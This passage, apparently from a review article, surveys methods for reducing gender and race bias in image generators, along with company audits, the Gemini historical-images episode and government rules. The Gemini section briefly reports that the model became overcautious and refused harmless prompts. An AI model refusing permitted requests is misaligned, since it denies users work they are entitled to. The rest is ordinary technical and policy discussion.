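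Across 153 occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average distance of the men's share from one half fell from 0.281 to 0.135, or from about a 78/22 split to 64/36. The gate correctly predicted the direction of the skew for 79% of occupations. A wrong prediction makes the skew worse, and the weights are fixed, so they are the same for slight and extreme skews. A version for skin tone lowered the distance from 0.209 to 0.127, but Wang and Specia tested it separately from gender. The experts are split by gender, and no test checked whether gender and skin tone become independent.

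CompDiff, a generator of medical images, comes closer to testing combinations. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, encode age, sex and race separately, outside the text prompt. A small network combines the three in pairs and then all together, and outputs one vector for each attribute and one for the combination. Each vector is trained to predict its own label. The separation is only partial, because the combined information also feeds into the vectors for age, sex and race.

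Ibrahim and colleagues removed 16 combinations of age, sex and race from two sets of chest X-rays, eight from each, and trained every method three times per set. For all 16 missing groups, CompDiff's images were on average the closest to real X-rays. On a medical version of FID, CompDiff scored 2.4 points better than naming the attributes in the prompt (95% interval 1.0 to 3.7). It scored 1.2 points better than a method that reweights the training loss, but the interval for that difference just includes zero. Two radiologists who didn't know which generator had made each image also rated CompDiff's highest.

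CompDiff produced better images but did not control the attributes better. In the main test, a classifier recovered the requested race from 94.9% of CompDiff's images and 98.0% of the prompt-based generator's, a difference that could be due to chance. Every request specified age, sex and race, so the experiment doesn't show who would appear if a prompt left them out.

The designs differ in who supplies the labels and in how far the tests reach:

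| Design | What it separates | Source of the labels | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoInD | Effects of labelled attributes on the prediction | The datasets | Six attributes of 3D shapes; two attributes of faces in Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | Known concepts from everything else | The datasets | 40 face attributes; 155 styles and characters in example images |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | Each known concept from the others | A trained classifier or CLIP | Face attributes and bird features |
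| MoESD | Images of women from images of men | Prompts for 1,530 synthetic training images | 153 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 |
| CompDiff | Age, sex and race from the clinical text | The medical datasets | Chest X-rays with 16 combinations left out |

### Rebalancing the data instead

If correlations come from the training data, a developer could remove them there and train as usual. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with over 150 CLIP models, each trained on a billion image-text pairs. CLIP does not generate images, but the results are relevant to generators that use it as their text encoder.

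Their algorithm gives each image a weight q such that

E[q(s − π)] ≈ 0 and E[q(s − π)y] ≈ 0

Here, s is 1 if the picture shows a woman, π is the target share of women, and y is 1 if the picture or its caption indicates a given occupation. The first condition corrects the share of women, and the second removes the link between gender and occupation. Female and male mechanics can receive different weights, so this reweighting can change the odds ratio, unlike correcting each attribute's share separately.

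A developer who could balance the 100 doctor images only by discarding some would lose most of them. To get equal numbers of women and men within each skin colour, the developer would keep 18 lighter-skinned women, 18 lighter-skinned men and two of each darker-skinned group. That leaves 40 images, 90% of which show lighter-skinned people. Requiring equal skin colours as well would leave eight images. The web data had far more images to spare, and balancing it removed only about 10%.

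Using balanced data for only the final 10% of training greatly reduced a model's general preference for "man" or "woman", but the link between gender and occupation weakened gradually, in proportion to the total time on balanced data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend using balanced data from the start. If a developer briefly fine-tunes a finished generator on balanced data, this may even out the overall shares of men and women but leave the correlations in place.

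Full training on balanced data did not remove the links either. One test gave a newer model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and had it choose which showed, say, a nurse. For the occupation with the largest gender gap, between 72% and 88% of the gap remained after balancing. It fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of photographs, from 38.2 to 33.7 on a second and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a third.

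Indirect links are one possible reason. Even if half the pilots in the data are women, cockpits look like machinery, and machinery may appear mostly with men elsewhere. Extending the balancing to remove links between gender and such related objects reduced the general preference for one gender but worsened the results for occupations, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once. The newer model used this extended balancing, so balancing only gender and occupation might have narrowed its gaps further.

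Balancing the data improved image recognition but made the model worse at matching images to captions. With better-filtered data and the newer model, both improved slightly. This suggests that balancing data doesn't have to make a model less useful, although nobody has repeated the experiment with an image generator.

### Combinations missing from the data

Rebalancing, like any form of reweighting, cannot help a group with no training images. Structural methods can, but not reliably. CoInD's accuracy on attribute combinations missing from the training data ranged from 9% for smiling men to 91% for the 3D shapes.

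The number of attribute combinations missing from the training data matters as well as the method. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) finds that accuracy on unseen combinations falls as more of them are missing, and that more training images help little. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), models trained on coloured shapes gained more from new combinations than from more examples of the same ones. A developer adding 10,000 photographs would probably do better to spread them across many rare combinations than to add to a few common ones.

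The type of generator may also matter. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) tested whether models could generate faces with a combination of three attributes that was missing from training. A generated face counted as a success if it was most similar to real faces with the same combination. A diffusion transformer succeeded 27% of the time and MaskGIT, which predicts discrete image tokens, succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Neither could reliably generate the missing combination without special training.

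### Unlabelled attributes and cultural links

A penalty on labelled attributes does not affect unlabelled ones. Suppose a developer labels gender and occupation but not skin colour. If CoInD works perfectly, women will be equally common among doctors and nurses, but they may still be lighter-skinned far more often than the men. Labelling skin colour would let the penalty act on that link, but age, body type and clothing would still be unlabelled. Gaudi and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a fixed list of attributes and must be retrained whenever the list grows.

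Cultural attributes cause a different problem, because some of their correlations should stay. With labels for celebration and gender, CoInD would push the generator toward showing boys as the guests of honour at quinceañeras. Traditional dress does not fit the method, because the score condition requires "traditional dress" to change a picture in the same way for every nationality, yet a Nigerian agbada and a Japanese kimono look nothing alike. Gaudi and colleagues restrict their method to attributes that do not influence one another and that each produce their own part of the picture, but nationality and dress meet neither condition.

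Since the penalty applies to pairs of attributes, a developer could exempt nationality and dress, but the generator would then keep the whole correlation from the data, including both customs and stereotypes. Nor can the developer use λ to choose a partial correlation, such as red dresses for most Indian brides but not all. Concept bottlenecks and CompDiff avoid this problem because they don't force attributes to be independent, but for the same reason they don't remove a stereotype unless someone sets the attributes.

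### From small datasets to general generators

Most of this evidence comes from digits, simple shapes, X-rays and cropped faces. Only MoESD was tested on a wide range of occupation prompts, and those tests measured one attribute at a time in models from 2022. No study here trains a general image generator from the start with an independence penalty.

Gaudi and colleagues show that the penalty has the same form for flow matching, with velocities in place of scores. It is less certain whether the condition suits the output of a large generator. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) studies a related structure, in which each part of a picture depends only on nearby pixels and on the relevant part of the request. Enforcing this structure let a model that had failed on simple scenes draw more objects than it had seen in training. In Stable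 Diffusion XL, the link between parts of the picture and parts of the prompt was mostly absent in the pixels, but Bradley found signs of it in the network's internal features. A penalty for a large generator might therefore work better on those features than on the final prediction.

Labels would be harder to obtain. The existing gender labels for LAION-400M could support an experiment on gender and occupation. Labels for gender and ethnicity combined are less reliable and far less complete.

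## Setting attributes in the prompt and choosing a target

A developer can change the prompt instead of the network. When a user asks for "a photo of a doctor", the system draws a combination of attributes at random and adds it to the prompt, which might become "a photo of a doctor, an older South Asian woman". The developer sets the odds of each combination and so controls the joint distribution directly, but has to decide what that distribution should be, and people disagree about it.

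### Drawing a combination for every picture

Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, write a generator's output for an open prompt as a mixture:

p(x | y) = Σ_z p(x | z, y) × p(z | y)

Here x is the picture, y the prompt and z the attributes that the prompt leaves open. The factor p(z | y) is the share of pictures that show each combination of attributes by default, and p(x | z, y) describes what pictures of that combination look like. Attribute sampling replaces the default shares with target shares π(z). If every picture shows the combination named in its prompt, the output matches π(z) except for random variation.

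For the 100 invented doctors, a target of 25% for each group would give about 25 of each and an odds ratio of 1, whereas reweighting leaves the ratio at 8.1. Sampling can fill an empty cell, and it works for someone who asks for only one picture, because each draw is independent of the others. It also allows partial correlations, such as red dresses for most Indian brides but not all. For this, the system has to draw whole combinations, because drawing each attribute separately with fixed probabilities can only produce independent attributes.

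Generators sometimes ignore part of a prompt. Let A(z → z′) be the chance that a prompt naming z produces a picture of z′. The share of z′ in the output is then

q(z′) = Σ_z π(z) × A(z → z′)

Suppose a developer requests lighter- and darker-skinned men and women equally often, but a fifth of the prompts for darker-skinned women produce lighter-skinned women. If the generator follows all other prompts, the images show 25% lighter-skinned men, 25% darker-skinned men, 30% lighter-skinned women and 20% darker-skinned women, an odds ratio of 1.5 between gender and skin tone. After measuring this failure, the developer can compensate by requesting darker-skinned women 31.25% of the time and lighter-skinned women 18.75%. No mix of requests will help if the generator never produces a group on request.

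For gender, at least, obedience can be high. Stable Diffusion 1.4 followed the stated gender 98.4% of the time in the test by Seshadri and colleagues. The more stubborn problem is everything that the longer prompt still leaves open. For an unlisted attribute u, such as clothing, and an obedient generator,

q(z, u) = π(z) × p(u | z, y)

and the last factor is still the generator's own. Take the earlier example of a generator that puts 60 of 100 Nigerian doctors and 1 of 100 German doctors in traditional dress. Choosing the nationality by coin flip leaves that odds ratio at 149. It may even make the stereotype more visible: if the generator hardly ever drew Nigerian doctors before, about 30% of all its doctors will now wear traditional dress.

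The developer can add dress, age and setting to the attributes the prompt specifies, but has to think of them first, and each one multiplies the number of combinations. Smith and colleagues call prompt changes a superficial patch because the associations stay in the model and return whenever someone uses it without the added text.

### Asking for diversity in general

A simpler version leaves the choice of attributes to the generator. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, compared plain prompts for five occupations with versions that added an instruction to ensure diversity of gender and ethnicity "across the batch" and to avoid stereotypes. They generated ten images per prompt with each of five models, and people labelled the images by gender and race. The table averages their results over the five occupations. The distance columns give the average gap between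 the share of women and 50%, in percentage points.

| Generator | Women, plain prompt | Women, with instruction | Distance, plain prompt | Distance, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 64% | 72% | 22 | 30 |
| Imagen 4 | 58% | 84% | 32 | 38 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% | 60% | 31 | 30 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 40% | 78% | 50 | 36 |
| Grok-2 Image | 40% | 82% | 50 | 48 |

The instruction raised the overall share of women from 52% to 75%, but the average distance from an even split fell only from 37.0 to 36.6 points. (With ten images, choosing gender by a fair coin would give an average distance of 12 points.) In some cases, the instruction replaced one uniform result with another. Grok-2's CEOs went from all men to all women. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's nurses were all white women with the plain prompt and all Black women with the instruction, so the joint distribution of race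 and gender was still concentrated in a single cell.

This is what one would expect if the generator handles each picture separately. A model drawing one nurse can't vary a whole batch, so the most it can do with the instruction is make that nurse less stereotypical. If it does so in the same way every time, the pictures become uniform again. Something other than the instruction has to choose the attributes at random for each picture.

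The samples are too small to rank the models, but swings from 0% to 100% are much too large to be due to chance. They are a good reason not to treat a request for diversity as the same as attribute sampling.

### Letting a language model list the attributes

FairT2I uses a language model to list the attributes that a prompt leaves open, along with their possible values. It then samples from the list and adds the result to the prompt, as in "gender: non-binary". Because the language model builds the list from the prompt, the method isn't limited to a fixed set of occupations and attributes. In one of the paper's examples, it varies the scenes generated for "Ha Long Bay".

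Sakurai and Sato's derivation assumes that the picture and the attribute are independent given the prompt, which can't be true of an attribute that is visible in the picture. They therefore use fixed weights for the groups, whereas the exact guidance for a half-finished picture would weight each group by how likely the picture is to belong to it. The mistake does no harm in practice, because a system that draws one value of the attribute and keeps it for the whole run samples the mixture correctly without this assumption. But averaging the predictions for several values at every step, which they suggest as a refinement, would favour pictures that fit all the values at once, such as androgynous faces.

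In the tests, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 listed the attributes, the system drew from each list with equal odds, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated the images. Twenty people rated sets of nine images on a five-point scale. For occupations, diversity rose from 2.79 to 3.92 with GPT-4o and 3.75 with DeepSeek-V3. The match with the prompt fell slightly, from 4.08 to 3.79 with GPT-4o and 3.93 with DeepSeek-V3, and image quality stayed about the same.

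Sakurai and Sato also counted combinations of gender and ethnicity, which few studies do. For each of five occupations, they generated 210 images per method and labelled them by comparing them with generated reference images of 54 such combinations. The table shows the largest group in each case.

| Occupation | Original model | With GPT-4o | With DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | White men, 68% | Caucasian men, 14% | Caucasian men and multiracial women, 14% each |
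| Programmer | Caucasian men, 21% | White men and Latino non-binary people, 7% each | Black men, 11% |
| Doctor | Latinx women and Caucasian men, 17% each | Black women, 31% | Black women, 20% |
| Housekeeper | Caucasian women, 48% | Hispanic men, 23% | Multiracial women, 34% |
| Nurse | Caucasian women, 39% | Multiracial women, 24% | Multiracial women, 49% |

The CEOs became far more varied, but the change is smaller than it looks in the table, which lists "White" and "Caucasian" as separate labels. Men with either label fell from 86% of CEOs to 24% with GPT-4o.

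For doctors, the result is far from the target. GPT-4o usually listed three genders and seven racial groups, so each combination should have received about 5% of the requests. But Black women made up 31% of the pictures, and the five largest groups made up 77%, up from 74% before. Either the generator didn't follow the prompts or the labels are wrong. Both are plausible, since matching faces to 54 overlapping categories is error-prone, and the counts don't show which explanation is right.

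With DeepSeek-V3, at least 94% of the nurses were still women, about the same as in the original model. (The paper's text gives 77% for the original, but the five largest groups in its table are all women and add up to 95%.) The likely cause is the list that DeepSeek-V3 produced. For 35 of the 131 occupations in the dataset, it included only one gender, so a random draw always returns that gender. The language model's stereotype can therefore replace the image generator's.

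Other evidence favors the method. In FairImagen's comparison, naming groups in the prompt produced more even shares of both gender and race than the paper's own edit did, with no loss of picture quality. FairImagen too scored gender and race separately. None of these studies runs the obvious test, which would be to draw attributes from a stated joint distribution, prompt a current generator with them, and count the combinations in the images using a classifier whose errors are known.

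### DALL-E 2 and its successors

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make the people in DALL-E 2's images better reflect the diversity of the world's population. It applied at the system level when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without stating race or gender. According to OpenAI, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement gives no starting rate, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also doesn't explain how the technique works, but users on the company's forum soon complained that OpenAI was changing their prompts.

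OpenAI reported that filtering DALL-E 2's training data as a precaution had created or amplified biases toward certain demographics. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes looser filters for sexual and violent imagery, which reduced the bias against generating women.

A later version of the product seems to have used attribute sampling. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) cites Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben's account of instructions that Leben extracted from GPT-4 in December 2023. The instructions required the model to specify gender and ancestry when it wrote image descriptions, and to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". The rule had disappeared a month later. Language models are often poor at random draws, so an instruction like this may not produce equal shares.

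### Gemini's historical pictures

Google's attempt failed publicly after it let its Gemini app generate pictures of people in early 2024. Within about three weeks, people were objecting to images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and to an apparent refusal to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google had paused the feature by 22 February (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

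Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious over time and refused harmless prompts.

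Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning rewrote prompts or changed the model. In the notation above, Google's error was to apply something closer to a single π(z) to all prompts, when the target has to be π(z | y), which depends on the prompt. "A German soldier in 1943" leaves age and hair colour open but very little about ethnicity. The same post says that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" should get exactly that. Any sampler therefore needs to determine which attributes are still open before it draws them, and this step is harder than the draw itself.

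### What the companies publish

OpenAI gave detailed demographic figures in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). It ran prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor" through DALL·E 3 and its successor, GPT-4o's image generator. These are the results for pictures of individuals:

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 21% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
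| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |

Race became much more varied and gender only a little. More than half of the prompts still gave the same gender 20 times in a row. A prompt with a 90/10 split would do that only about 12% of the time. Many of these prompts must therefore be more skewed than that.

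The addendum counts each attribute separately. With 21% women and 33% people who are not White, women who are not White could make up anything from 0% to 21% of the pictures.

It also includes a test for the kind of error that Gemini made. For prompts such as "The founding fathers", OpenAI checked whether the people matched the expected attributes, and the score rose from 92% to 97%. The test uses only prompts that OpenAI considers to have one right answer, so it doesn't cover requests where history allows a little variety, such as a ship's crew in 1800.

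Balestrio's audit of the later GPT Image 1.5 found about 97% White people, compared with 67% here. The prompts and classifiers differ, so the comparison can't show that the newer model is worse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and its successor, the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), don't settle the question either. They report how well the systems block sexual, violent and otherwise forbidden pictures, but not the shares of people pictured by gender, race or skin tone.

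The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), also called Nano Banana 2, includes ratings for visual quality, editing and infographics. It also includes a promise of "historically accurate scenes", but no demographic results. On the model's product page, Google DeepMind says it runs evaluations on representation. The companies may well test more than they publish, but an outsider can't use these cards to extend OpenAI's 2025 figures, let alone to see results for combinations of attributes.

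### Which distribution to ask for

One argument for equal shares is that a generated doctor does not depict a real doctor, and nothing in the prompt "a photo of a doctor" favours a man. Glickman and Sharot's experiment also suggests that skewed pictures influence whom people pick for a job. As Sakurai and Sato note, workforce figures reflect discrimination and unequal access to education. A generator that copies those figures helps make the resulting imbalance look natural. The weakness of equal shares is that they depend on how the developer divides people into groups. If the groups are White, Black, Latino and Asian, each gets 25% of the pictures. If Asian people are split into East, South and Southeast Asian, each of the six groups gets about 17%, and Asian people as a whole get half.

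Supporters of matching real population shares can reply that a picture of an occupation also informs people about it. A careers brochure that shows equal numbers of male and female welders may give pupils a false idea of the trade. Matching the workforce would also remove the exaggeration that many audits report. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce figures.

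But the target then depends on the country and year, which someone has to choose. OpenAI's 2022 aim shows why the choice is difficult, since about half of the world's population are women but the same isn't true of its firefighters. Targets for combinations of attributes are also harder to set in practice. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual table of occupations lists the share of women and the share of each racial group separately, so it can't be used to work out how many workers are, for example, Black women.

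The shares could also depend on where the user is. OpenAI's addendum says its data do not imply a single correct balance, and it describes images that are "more localized to any one user's particular location" as an eventual goal. A teacher in Nairobi who wants a picture of a classroom probably has a Kenyan one in mind, and a target based on US statistics or equal shares of seven racial groups would not produce it. But location doesn't always indicate what the user wants, since the same teacher may be illustrating a story set in Tokyo. A local target would also rarely show minorities in a country where they are a small share of the population.

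Historical accuracy is more a limit on these targets than an alternative to them. If a prompt names the founding fathers, a picture that changes what they looked like is wrong, whatever the developer thinks about representation in general. A user can still explicitly ask for something inaccurate, and OpenAI says that its model should follow such a request. Prompts that only suggest a period are harder, because someone has to judge how varied people were in that period, and popular images of the past may understate that variety.

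Finally, a developer could add nothing unless the user asks, because only the user knows what the picture is for. Popular AI collects complaints from people whose characters changed ethnicity between storyboard frames, and from a developer whose prompt about a child called Kate making pizza with friends came back with five ethnicities added. It also cites a study in which 1,891 participants tried to reproduce target images, and automatic prompt rewriting removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2. That figure covers rewriting in general rather than diversity rules specifically, but it shows that unrequested detail can interfere with a precise request.

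This position is difficult to defend because even an untouched generator has no neutral setting. Balestrio's prompts for a person gave 94% women on one commercial model and 71% men on another. The number of sampling steps, the guidance scale and the filters on the training data all affect who appears, and a developer has to choose each of them. "No intervention" is therefore more convincing as a rule about who may change a request than as a claim about what share of images each group should have. Showing the user the rewritten prompt, as one of OpenAI's APIs does, partly answers the complaint.

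These targets can recommend opposite corrections. In the test by the EquiSteer researchers, women made up 15% of 1,000 pilots from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Women hold roughly a tenth of pilot jobs in the United States. Equal shares would require turning about 350 of the men into women, while workforce shares would require turning about 50 of the women into men. Each correction looks like added bias from the other side. (The programmers' clothes in the InterMit study showed the same reversal.)

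Sakurai and Sato offer a way to choose a point in between. If r(z) is the real share of a group, the target is

π(z) ∝ r(z)^(1/T)

At a temperature T of 1, the formula gives the real shares, and as T grows, the shares become more equal. At T = 2, a 90/10 workforce becomes a 75/25 target. The formula also weakens correlations when the developer applies it to combinations of attributes. If the real medical workforce had the invented shares of 42, 38, 18 and 2%, the target at T = 2 would be 35, 34, 23 and 8%, and the odds ratio would fall from 8.1 to 2.9. This is the opposite of guidance because the formula uses a power below 1 instead of above it. Sakurai and Sato tested only equal shares, and the formula provides no basis for choosing a temperature.

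### Governments

The Gemini episode reached US policy in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the founding fathers and Vikings in pictures. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that put historical accuracy first in factual answers and stay ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies in December 2025.

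The order governs federal purchases, not what companies offer the public. It covers models that can produce text, so a chat assistant that also draws would fall under it, but a separate image generator might not. Developers may build in a value judgment if the user asked for it or can easily find out about it, and vendors can comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A hidden rule that adds ancestries to prompts would be hard to defend under these terms, but a published one might pass. The order targets judgments that developers add on purpose, so a generator that draws almost only White people because of its training data would not obviously violate it.

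By contrast, China requires providers of public generative AI services, including image generators, to take measures against discrimination by ethnicity, gender, age and other attributes when they choose training data and build models. These rules have been in force since August 2023. Neither government specifies what share of generated doctors should be women.
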